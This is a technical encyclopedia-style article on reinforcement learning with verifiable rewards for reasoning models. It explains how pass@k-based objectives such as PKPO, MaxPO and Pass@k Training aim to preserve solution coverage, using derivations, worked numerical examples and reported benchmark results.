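# Objectives that reward diversity or rare correct solutions in reasoning reinforcement learning

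## Reasoning reinforcement learning and the loss of solution coverage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose solutions can be checked by a program, called a verifier. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the verifier marks each one correct or incorrect, and the training makes correct attempts more likely. The verifier may compare a final answer with the known one, run unit tests on code, or check a formal proof, as the proof assistant Lean does. RLVR became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

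Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but it can shrink the set of problems the model solves when it gets many attempts. Many attempts are often practical. For example, a programmer with a test suite can run a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes. Since 2025, researchers have proposed training objectives meant to prevent this loss. Some reward a set of attempts if at least one succeeds, while others give extra reward for solutions or answers that the model rarely produces.

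### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base model is the same model as it stood before the training. In each step the policy writes a group of G responses to a prompt, often 8 or 16 of them, and the verifier gives response i a reward r_i of 1 or 0. The algorithm then turns the rewards into advantages, signed weights that set how strongly the update makes each response more or less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which most of the later work modifies, normalises the rewards within the group:

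A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 1 response out of 8 is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each incorrect one gets about −0.38. With 4 correct out of 8, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. In general, if a share p of the group is correct, a correct response gets √((1−p)/p) and an incorrect one gets −√(p/(1−p)). Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this form for large groups in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. A rare correct response therefore gets a large weight if it appears in the group.

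The update changes the policy's parameters to raise or lower the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage. GRPO limits this change by clipping the objective, so that a response stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction of its advantage. It can also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from a reference model. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) point out in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that when the responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only through the KL term. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one.

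### Success over many attempts

The usual measure of what a model can do with repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. For a problem with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is simply p. Averaged over a set of problems at large k, pass@k gives the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves within that many samples.

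The slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, so raising p by one percentage point improves pass@1 equally on any problem. At k = 64 the slope is about 34 when p = 0.01 and about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ when p = 0.6, so nearly all changes in pass@64 come from problems the model rarely solves.

This is enough to make the two measures part company. Take a test of two problems, and suppose that training improves the easy one a good deal while the hard one loses most of the little it had:

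| | p before | p after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hard problem | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Training raised single-sample accuracy by almost half but lowered coverage by 21 points. The base model already has higher coverage at k = 4. Because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, updates on the easy one can change the probability of solving the hard one. GRPO does not lower that probability directly, since most groups for the hard problem contain no success and produce no update.

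He et al. assume that each update multiplies the probability p of a correct solution by 1.2, and find that pass@k rises most on problems where p is near 1/k. For small proportional increases, the gain is largest at exactly p = 1/k. At k = 512, increasing p from 1/512 to 1.2/512 raises pass@k from 0.63 to 0.70, whereas increasing p from 0.5 to 0.6 has no measurable effect.

In practice p is unknown, and evaluators estimate pass@k from n ≥ k samples of which c are correct:

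estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct sample. With n = 256, c = 1 and k = 64, the estimate is 0.25. Putting the observed rate 1/256 into the formula for pass@k would give 0.22. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, while the counting formula is unbiased.

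### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on this measure. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME 2024 competition. The paper also covered code generation and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. Shao and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern while developing GRPO, but on one model and two benchmarks.

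They also followed a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others and on the easier MATH500. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
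| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the test problems, most of the coverage loss came late in training. The first 150 steps raised single-sample accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered coverage by 0.8, while the next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4. On MATH500, coverage rose before it fell. In the paper's comparison of six RL algorithms, all six slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, and three matched or beat it on the Omni-MATH test. The claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore somewhat too strong given the paper's own results, at least early in training.

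Yue and colleagues also concluded that RLVR teaches no new reasoning and only makes existing reasoning easier to sample. Under this view, called the sharpening hypothesis, training concentrates probability on responses the base model already produced often. With repeated sampling on AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a range of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though that check used only two problems. By contrast, when they tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, the distilled model's whole pass@k curve lay above the base model's.

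Some obvious remedies did not close the gap. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's helped a little, as did using groups of 32 responses instead of 8. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point.

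### Lucky answers

Wen and colleagues object to Pass@K itself because a response to a math problem can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and a base model given a thousand attempts will sometimes do so. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the chains, with manual checks on its reliability. DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained model, scored higher than its base model on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

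They add a theorem about why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the probability of a correct answer given sound reasoning, and β the probability given unsound reasoning. If α > β, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage under GRPO and unsound reasoning a negative one. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and sound reasoning in a fifth of the responses, the expected advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36. The theorem assumes a large group containing both successes and failures, so it barely applies to the problems on which coverage is lost, where most groups contain no success.

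Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, but they cannot fully explain the crossing. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought by hand for the hardest problems solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, against 23 of 25 for the trained model; on AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, and code is better evidence because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. Their curves crossed on code too, although Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from Chen and colleagues (2025), in which an RL-trained model kept its lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. He and colleagues found the crossing in Lean, whose checker accepts only complete proofs. They attribute it to a rank bias, in which GRPO reinforces the correct proofs that were already probable and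 neglects the rare ones.

### When the loss occurs, and on which problems

Another reply is that the measurements are correct but the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training exploits what the policy already does and may narrow coverage, while prolonged training explores and can widen it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains this shift by how the policy samples tokens. At first it mostly samples tokens it has already explored, and better but improbable tokens come up often enough to gain probability only after the high-reward explored tokens are saturated.

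The runs with published step-by-step figures are mostly evidence against the two-stage view. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the MATH training problems). Between epoch 5 and epoch 20, pass@1 averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage, measured by pass@256, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems kept rising, and by the end the policy solved 64% of them at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%. This does not refute the two-stage view, since coverage might recover with longer training, but neither this run nor the one by Yue and colleagues shows any sign of that.

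Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining and explain it through the slope of pass@k. If one response in eight is correct, the obvious estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is then 1 to within about 10⁻¹⁵. Any further update on that problem can sharpen the policy but can hardly add coverage. The argument is a bit too quick for rare successes, because a problem with p = 0.002 also produces a success in 1.6% of groups of eight, and its true pass@256 is only 0.40. As an account of most updates it seems right. When Yuan and colleagues restricted training to problems with no success in the current group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Under GRPO such groups would give no update. Their set-up scores a failure as −1, which leaves room for an update that pushes probability away from the eight failures.)

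They also found that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number of solvable problems were no longer solved. A fall in average coverage can therefore hide some real gains. Some of the apparent gains will be sampling luck, though, because a problem with a 0.002 chance of success per attempt has a 60% chance of no successes in 256 attempts.

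*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the problems lost in training are those the base model solves rarely but recoverably, with a per-sample success rate p below 0.10 and pass@256 above 0.4. As p rises from 0.002 to 0.10, the share of groups of eight with no success falls from 98% to 43%, and updates from easier problems move the shared parameters in the meantime. This reasoning is sound, but the experiment needs replication. Zhou's GRPO averages on the Omni-MATH test, 25.1 and 68.3, match to the decimal what Yue and colleagues reported after 150 steps, although Zhou describes 1,000 steps with twice as many prompts in each. The counts of lost problems are also hard to reconcile, with about 201 in total in one table and about 654 in the rare-but-recoverable group alone in another.

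Coverage does not always fall. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared them with their base models at up to 1,024 samples. The most common outcome was higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model almost never solves, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. This is consistent with a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that coverage tends to increase where the base model's coverage is low. The change also depends on the training data. Adding 5,000 coding problems reversed its direction on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

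Cheng and colleagues use one model to explain why coverage can shrink or grow. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training favours strategies that worked on the training problems. Coverage shrinks when a test problem needs a strategy that training has suppressed. It can also grow, even though the policy has learned no new strategy, when training has amplified a rare strategy that is valid for the test problem.

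### Coverage, answers and strategies

Papers on this subject use "diversity" for at least three quantities. Coverage is the share of problems solved within a given number of samples. Answer diversity is the number of different final answers among the samples for a problem, right or wrong. Strategy diversity is the number of different methods among the correct solutions to a problem. It makes sense to compare models' strategy diversity over equal numbers of correct solutions, since a model with more of them will show more methods by chance.

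Each can change while the others stay put. Take a problem whose correct answer is 12, and a policy that produces only the answers 12, 15 and 18:

| | P(12), correct | P(15) | P(18) | Methods among correct solutions | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | half algebra, half enumeration | 0.47 |
| Only coverage changes | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.70 | half algebra, half enumeration | 1.00 |
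| Only answer diversity changes | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | half algebra, half enumeration | 0.47 |
| Only strategy diversity changes | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | all algebra | 0.47 |

In the second row, 12 and 15 have swapped probabilities. A batch of samples still contains as many different answers on average, but the correct one is now almost always among them. In the third row, a wrong answer has vanished, which does not lower pass@k. In the last row, a whole method has vanished, but pass@k does not reflect the loss because it depends only on the total probability of correct responses. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) emphasizes that the expected reward in RLVR also does not depend on how probability is divided among correct solutions.

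Answer diversity is the easiest of the three to observe during training, because a program can compare two final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) reports fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. It also finds that the loss of answer diversity spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones.

Strategies are harder to count, since someone has to decide when two solutions use the same method. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions, had a language model describe the strategy of every response, right or wrong, and grouped the descriptions. The mean number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. On one programming question, the base model's responses used three approaches, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used the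 same one. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples.

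## Pass-at-k Policy Optimization: training on the best of k samples

Ordinary RLVR maximises pass@1, so an obvious remedy for lost coverage is to maximise pass@k instead. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) of Google DeepMind showed how to do this for any k up to the number of responses sampled per prompt. Their method, PKPO, changes only the rewards given to the reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper appeared in May 2025, two months after researchers at Meta had handled the special case where k equals the number of samples.

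### When k equals the number of samples

In the Meta work, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, sample k responses to a prompt and treat them as one set, which succeeds if any response in it does. The simplest unbiased estimate of the gradient multiplies the best reward in the set by the sum of the gradients of all k log-probabilities. This is very noisy, because one success raises the probability of every response in the set, failures included. They therefore subtract the best reward that the set would have had without the response:

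A_i = max(r_1, …, r_k) − max(all the rewards except r_i)

The subtracted term does not depend on response i, so the estimate stays unbiased. With rewards of 0 and 1, A_i is 1 if response i is the only correct one and 0 otherwise. If two responses are correct, neither gets credit, because the other one is enough for the set to succeed. This makes the training signal sparse. At k = 8, a set has exactly one correct response 39% of the time when p = 1/8, but only 3% of the time when p = 0.5 and 7% when p = 0.01.

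They also tried subtracting the mean of the k advantages, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate. The bias is mild because, on average, the variant follows the gradient of pass@(k − 1), so at k = 8 it trains for pass@7.

The main test used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, trained with k = 8 on about 12,000 competition programming problems from CodeContests. TACO is a second programming benchmark, which they kept out of the training data. Scores are in percent:

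| Training objective | CodeContests test, pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | TACO hard, pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| pass@8, biased variant | 19.3 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 7.0 | 21.9 |

On CodeContests, training for pass@8 gave a pass@100 12 points higher than ordinary training did, but single-sample accuracy was 5.6 points lower. On TACO's hard problems, single-sample accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. During training, pass@8 fell under the ordinary objective and rose under Pass-at-k Policy Optimization.

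Results were weaker in mathematics. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH test set, ordinary training did about as well as pass-at-k training at pass@4 and fell behind only at 16 and 64 samples. The 70B model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the MATH training problems, which left few sets of samples with exactly one success to learn from.

### Averaging over every subset

Training usually samples more than k responses per problem. Walder and Karkhanis average over all possible sets of k responses, so the result doesn't depend on how the responses are grouped. With 16 responses and k = 4, for example, they average over every possible set of four rather than splitting the responses into four separate sets.

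Suppose c of the n responses are correct. The counting formula for pass@k averages a score over all C(n, k) subsets of size k. A subset scores 1 if it contains a correct response and 0 otherwise. The gradient estimate multiplies each subset's score by the sum of the log-probability gradients for all n responses, then averages over the subsets. Responses outside a subset contribute nothing on average because the subset's score does not depend on them, so their terms can be dropped. The weight on response i is then the number of subsets that include it and score 1, divided by C(n, k).

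If response i is correct, every subset that includes it succeeds. There are C(n − 1, k − 1) of these, and dividing by C(n, k) gives

reward of a correct response = k/n

If it is incorrect, the subset succeeds only if one of the other k − 1 members is correct:

reward of an incorrect response = (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The bracket is the usual estimate of pass@(k − 1), computed from the other n − 1 responses.

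Take n = 8 and k = 4. There are 70 subsets, and each response belongs to 35 of them. If only one response is correct, its reward is 35/70 = 0.50. Each incorrect response shares 15 of its 35 subsets with the correct one and gets 15/70 ≈ 0.214. The remaining cases are:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Correct, k = 4 | Incorrect, k = 4 | Gap, k = 4 | Gap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
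| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.443 | 0.057 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 |

Incorrect responses get credit because the objective scores sets of responses. Someone who draws four programs and keeps one that passes loses nothing if the other three fail. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that the update takes positive steps towards some incorrect samples. But adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so on average only the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect responses matters. The credit therefore reduces the penalty for an incorrect response, and reduces it more on easier problems.

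The gap multiplied by n is an unbiased estimate of the slope of pass@k, k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 1, the gap is 0.125 regardless of how many responses are correct, so a problem the model solves half the time keeps changing the shared parameters. With k = 4, the gap is 20 times smaller with four correct responses than with one, and the signal nearly disappears on easy problems.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the transformed rewards in a group take just two values, and GRPO's normalisation turns any two distinct values into the same pair of advantages. For one success in eight, rewards of 0.50 and 0.214 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. PKPO therefore loses most of its effect unless the update avoids dividing by the standard deviation of the transformed rewards.

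The method also has two limits with any estimator. It cannot train for k larger than n, because pass@k has no unbiased estimator that uses fewer than k samples. And if all n responses fail, every reward is zero for any k.

### Graded rewards

Some verifiers give partial scores, such as the share of unit tests a program passes. The natural extension of pass@k is then the expected best score among k responses, which Walder and Karkhanis write as max@k. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest, g_1 ≤ … ≤ g_n, and count how many subsets have each score as their maximum:

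estimated max@k = Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) g_i / C(n, k)

When the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score is the maximum of every subset whose other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it. For example, if four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests and k = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate is 0.70, compared with a mean score of 0.425. The reward of a single response is, as before, the sum of the maxima of the subsets that include it, divided by C(n, k). The four rewards here are 0.283, 0.283, 0.333 and 0.500. With sorting, the total computation grows only as k + n log n.

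A larger k makes the optimal policy more tolerant of risk. In a toy problem, the policy draws a number x from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 and learns only the mean. The reward is x² if x is between 0 and 1 and zero otherwise, so a sample just above 1 earns nothing. As k grows, the optimal mean moves closer to 1, because one sample just below 1 is enough for a high reward.

### Two baselines, and a later correction

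Policy gradient methods reduce noise by subtracting from each response's reward a baseline that does not depend on that response. The usual baseline, the average reward of the other responses, would introduce bias here because the transformed reward of another response j depends on subsets that include response i. Walder and Karkhanis propose two alternatives. The first removes response i from the group, recomputes the transformed rewards of the other n − 1 responses using subsets of size k, and subtracts their average. The second takes each subset of size k that includes response i and subtracts the best score among the other k − 1 responses from the subset's best score. When k = n, the second method reduces to the formula of Tang and colleagues.

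Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, later proposed a third version, called MaxPO. Its advantage is proportional to the average score of the sets that include response i minus the average score of the sets that exclude it. For n = 8 and k = 4, on a common scale, the four versions give:

| Version | 1 of 8 correct: correct / incorrect | 4 of 8 correct: correct / incorrect |
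|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.500 / 0.214 | 0.500 / 0.486 |
| Baseline from sets of size k | 0.500 / −0.112 | −0.055 / −0.086 |
| Baseline from sets of size k − 1 | 0.500 / 0 | 0.057 / 0 |
| MaxPO | 0.500 / −0.071 | 0.014 / −0.014 |

All four versions have the same expected gradient and differ only in noise. With the size-k baseline and four successes, for example, the update pushes down even the correct responses, though less than the incorrect ones. Walder and Karkhanis used the size-(k − 1) baseline in their language model experiments, after it had the lowest variance of the methods they compared in the toy problem. With this baseline and binary rewards, incorrect responses get exactly zero credit, so the mathematics runs don't include the credit for wrong answers that is the most striking part of the derivation.

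Takashiro and colleagues object that these advantages are never negative, so the baseline is too low and leaves avoidable noise in the gradient. MaxPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with PKPO, MaxPO raised average pass@256 by 2.4% on the Llama model and 5.2% on the Qwen model. A proxy for gradient variance was 77.4% lower by the end of training on Llama. GRPO remained competitive at very small k. The gain at 256 samples is evidence that part of PKPO's shortfall in coverage came from the estimator rather than the objective.

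### Results in mathematics and programming

Walder and Karkhanis trained two Gemma2 models and Llama3.1-8B with n = 16 responses per prompt, repeating each run with three random seeds. The mathematics runs used the training and test parts of MATH. For programming they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward, and tested on HumanEval. The comparison run, k = 1, is ordinary training with a leave-one-out mean as its baseline. Scores are in percent:

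| Model and task | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, MATH | 15.91 | 14.19 | 35.02 | 40.73 |
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.24 | 20.69 | 42.59 | 48.37 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.15 | 48.63 | 56.83 | 61.88 |
| Gemma2-2B, code | 19.82 | 17.94 | 42.04 | 52.83 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.71 | 35.75 | 60.98 | 71.91 |
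| Llama3.1-8B, code | 67.38 | 63.57 | 72.84 | 79.33 |

Pass@16 rose by 5 to 6 points in mathematics and by 6 to 11 in programming. Pass@1 fell by 1.5 to 4 points in all six comparisons. The standard errors are below one point, so both effects are probably real. On any single problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, so the drop in pass@1 must come from how training is divided among problems, which a later section explains.

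The choice of k controls the tradeoff between pass@1 and pass@16. On MATH with Gemma2-9B, k = 2 gave about half the gain in pass@16 and half the loss in pass@1. The model trained with a given k also tended to score best at that number of samples. At four samples, for example, the k = 4 run scored 34.93 and the k = 8 run scored 33.68. On the MATH training problems, runs with larger k kept a higher entropy (more random output) and found a correct solution to more problems during training.

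Simply rewarding randomness worked much less well. Walder and Karkhanis added an entropy bonus to ordinary training, tried several strengths, and reported the best one for each model and task. On MATH with Gemma2-9B, the bonus lowered pass@1 to 20.85, almost as low as training with k = 8 did, but raised pass@16 to only 43.95.

The method of Tang and colleagues is the case k = n = 16. It trains directly for pass@16 but reached only 44.82 on that measure, compared with 48.37 for k = 8. The likely reason is variance. With k = n, a group of 16 gives a signal only if exactly one response is correct, while with k = 8 any group with one to nine correct responses gives one. Training directly for a measure is evidently not always the best way to raise it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on a maze task and on GSM8K, where PKPO set to k = 16 scored lower than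 a competing method on pass@k for every k, including 16. That method maximises the logarithm of the success probability, and its gradient is a sum of the pass@k gradients for all k, each weighted by 1/k.

Small differences in these results are weak evidence. In the Llama programming run with k = 1, the second attempt adds 0.07 points (pass@2 is 67.45) and the next two add 1.77. For a fixed policy, each attempt adds no more than the one before it, so the third and fourth together could add at most 0.14. Separate samples for each column might explain the discrepancy, since the standard errors are about 0.8, but the paper does not specify whether it used them.

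More seriously for the question of coverage, the tables omit the base models and stop at 16 samples. The base models tested by Yue and colleagues often overtook their trained versions only at tens or hundreds of samples. PKPO clearly preserves more multi-sample success than ordinary training does, but it is still unknown whether it restores coverage to the base model's level.

### Problems on which ordinary training stalls

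The largest gains came from ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a transformation from a few examples. Walder and Karkhanis used its easy public subset, which was still very hard for these models, and held out a fifth of the tasks for testing. Training continued until the share of training tasks solved at least once had stopped changing for 1,000 steps. For Gemma2-9B, in percent:

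| Training | Training tasks solved at least once | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| k = n = 16 (Tang and colleagues) | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 |
| k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |

Llama3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a pass@1 of 3.3 after training with k = 1 and 29.7 with k = 8. The trade-off did not appear here, since training with k = 8 also gave by far the best single-sample accuracy. The first column somewhat overstates the advantage of the successful runs, because runs that kept finding new solutions lasted longer and drew more samples. This does not affect the test scores.

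The reason the method helped so much is less clear. Since groups without a correct response give no update, the gain has to come from groups with at least one. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that the method improves exploration, which is consistent with the higher entropy in their MATH runs. If training stops sharpening the policy on puzzles it already solves, the policy stays varied for longer and has more chances to find rare solutions to other puzzles.

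That account implies that PKPO should fail when the model almost never gets a first success, and Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found this in *POPE*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems chosen because the model almost never solved them, even with many attempts. Optimising pass@k did not make more of the problems solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of k did worse. The two results are compatible if the ARC puzzles were hard but occasionally solvable, as the 12% of tasks solved under k = 1 suggests. In that case, the claim that PKPO unblocks learning on hard problems holds only for problems the model can sometimes solve.

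### Lowering k during training

PKPO accepts any k up to n, so k can change during a run. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that, so that the policy would explore before it consolidated. Pass@1 rose faster after the switch. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they measured.

Lowering k did remove the pass@1 loss in this experiment, but the evidence is thin. Walder and Karkhanis show curves for a single schedule, give no table of final scores, and again measure nothing beyond 16 samples. Researchers at ByteDance later built a two-stage recipe on the same idea, which the next section describes. The length of the second stage probably matters a good deal, because that stage is ordinary training and most of the coverage loss in the run that Yue and colleagues followed came late. A policy that trains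 at k = 1 for long enough might lose the coverage that the first stage preserved, and Walder and Karkhanis do not test how long the benefit lasts.

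## Pass@k Training: multi-sample success first, single-sample accuracy second

If training on pass@k keeps a policy varied, that policy may be a better starting point for ordinary training than the original model. Chen, Qin and colleagues at Renmin University of China and ByteDance Seed tested this in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (August 2025). They train on pass@k first and then on single-attempt reward, which they call pass@1 training. They argue that pass@1 training penalizes failed attempts even when these contain a sound idea, so the policy settles early on safe responses and stops improving. Under pass@k, a failed attempt receives little penalty as long as another one in the set succeeds.

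Walder and Karkhanis had derived an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient. Chen and colleagues instead applied GRPO's normalisation to the scores of whole sets of responses. They did this in three ways, each of which needed less computation or was less noisy than the one before.

### From fixed sets to a formula

The simplest version splits the n responses to a prompt into separate sets of k. A set scores 1 if it contains a correct response and 0 otherwise. The algorithm normalises these scores across the sets and gives every response its set's normalised score as its advantage.

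Suppose eight responses, only one of them correct, are split at random into two sets of k = 4. The set with the correct response scores 1 and the other scores 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The three incorrect responses in the correct response's set also get +1. Each incorrect response has a 3/7 chance of being in that set, so its expected advantage is 3/7 − 4/7 ≈ −0.14. If four responses are correct, 34 of the 35 possible splits put a correct response in both sets, and in those splits the prompt gives no training signal.

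This version needs a lot of sampling, since 32 sets of 4 take 128 responses. The bootstrap version draws sets at random from one pool, so a response can belong to several. Each response then receives the sum of its sets' advantages. With 32 responses, the bootstrap version performed better than fixed sets made from the same number and came close to fixed sets made from 128. But the random draw adds noise, and pass@k fell sharply around step 400 of a bootstrap run.

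The closed-form version removes the draw by counting all C(n, k) possible sets. If w of the n responses are wrong, the share of sets that succeed is

s = 1 − C(w, k) / C(n, k)

and the standard deviation of the set scores is √(s(1 − s)). A correct response belongs only to successful sets, while an incorrect one gets the average advantage of the sets it belongs to:

advantage of a correct response = (1 − s) / √(s(1 − s))

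advantage of an incorrect response = [1 − s − C(w − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)] / √(s(1 − s))

The fraction in the second formula is the share of an incorrect response's sets that fail. With n = 8, k = 4 and 7 wrong responses, 35 of the 70 sets fail, so s and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct response gets +1. Each incorrect response belongs to 35 sets, of which 20 fail, and gets (0.5 − 20/35)/0.5 ≈ −0.14. With 4 wrong responses, only one set fails, and the advantages are +0.12 for correct responses and −0.12 for incorrect ones. With fewer than 4 wrong, no set can fail, so there is no training signal. The calculation needs only n, k and the number of correct responses, so the method takes no more compute than pass@1 training with the same n.

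Before the division by the standard deviation, these advantages are proportional to those of MaxPO, a later estimator from Takashiro and colleagues. The division moves some weight back to easier problems, so the update no longer follows the gradient of pass@k exactly. It reduces how much larger the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect responses is with one success in eight than with four, from 20 times as large to about 5 times. Chen and colleagues normalise the scores of sets, which avoids the problem that GRPO's normalisation over single responses causes for PKPO.

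### Which problems get the weight

To compare the two kinds of training, Chen and colleagues add up the absolute advantages of all responses to a prompt. This total shows roughly how hard an update pushes on that problem. For eight responses:

| Correct responses | pass@1 training: correct / incorrect | Total | pass@4 training: correct / incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 5.3 | +1.00 / −0.14 | 2.0 |
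| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 6.9 | +0.52 / −0.17 | 2.1 |
| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | 7.7 | +0.28 / −0.17 | 1.7 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 8.0 | +0.12 / −0.12 | 1.0 |
| 5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 7.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 6.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
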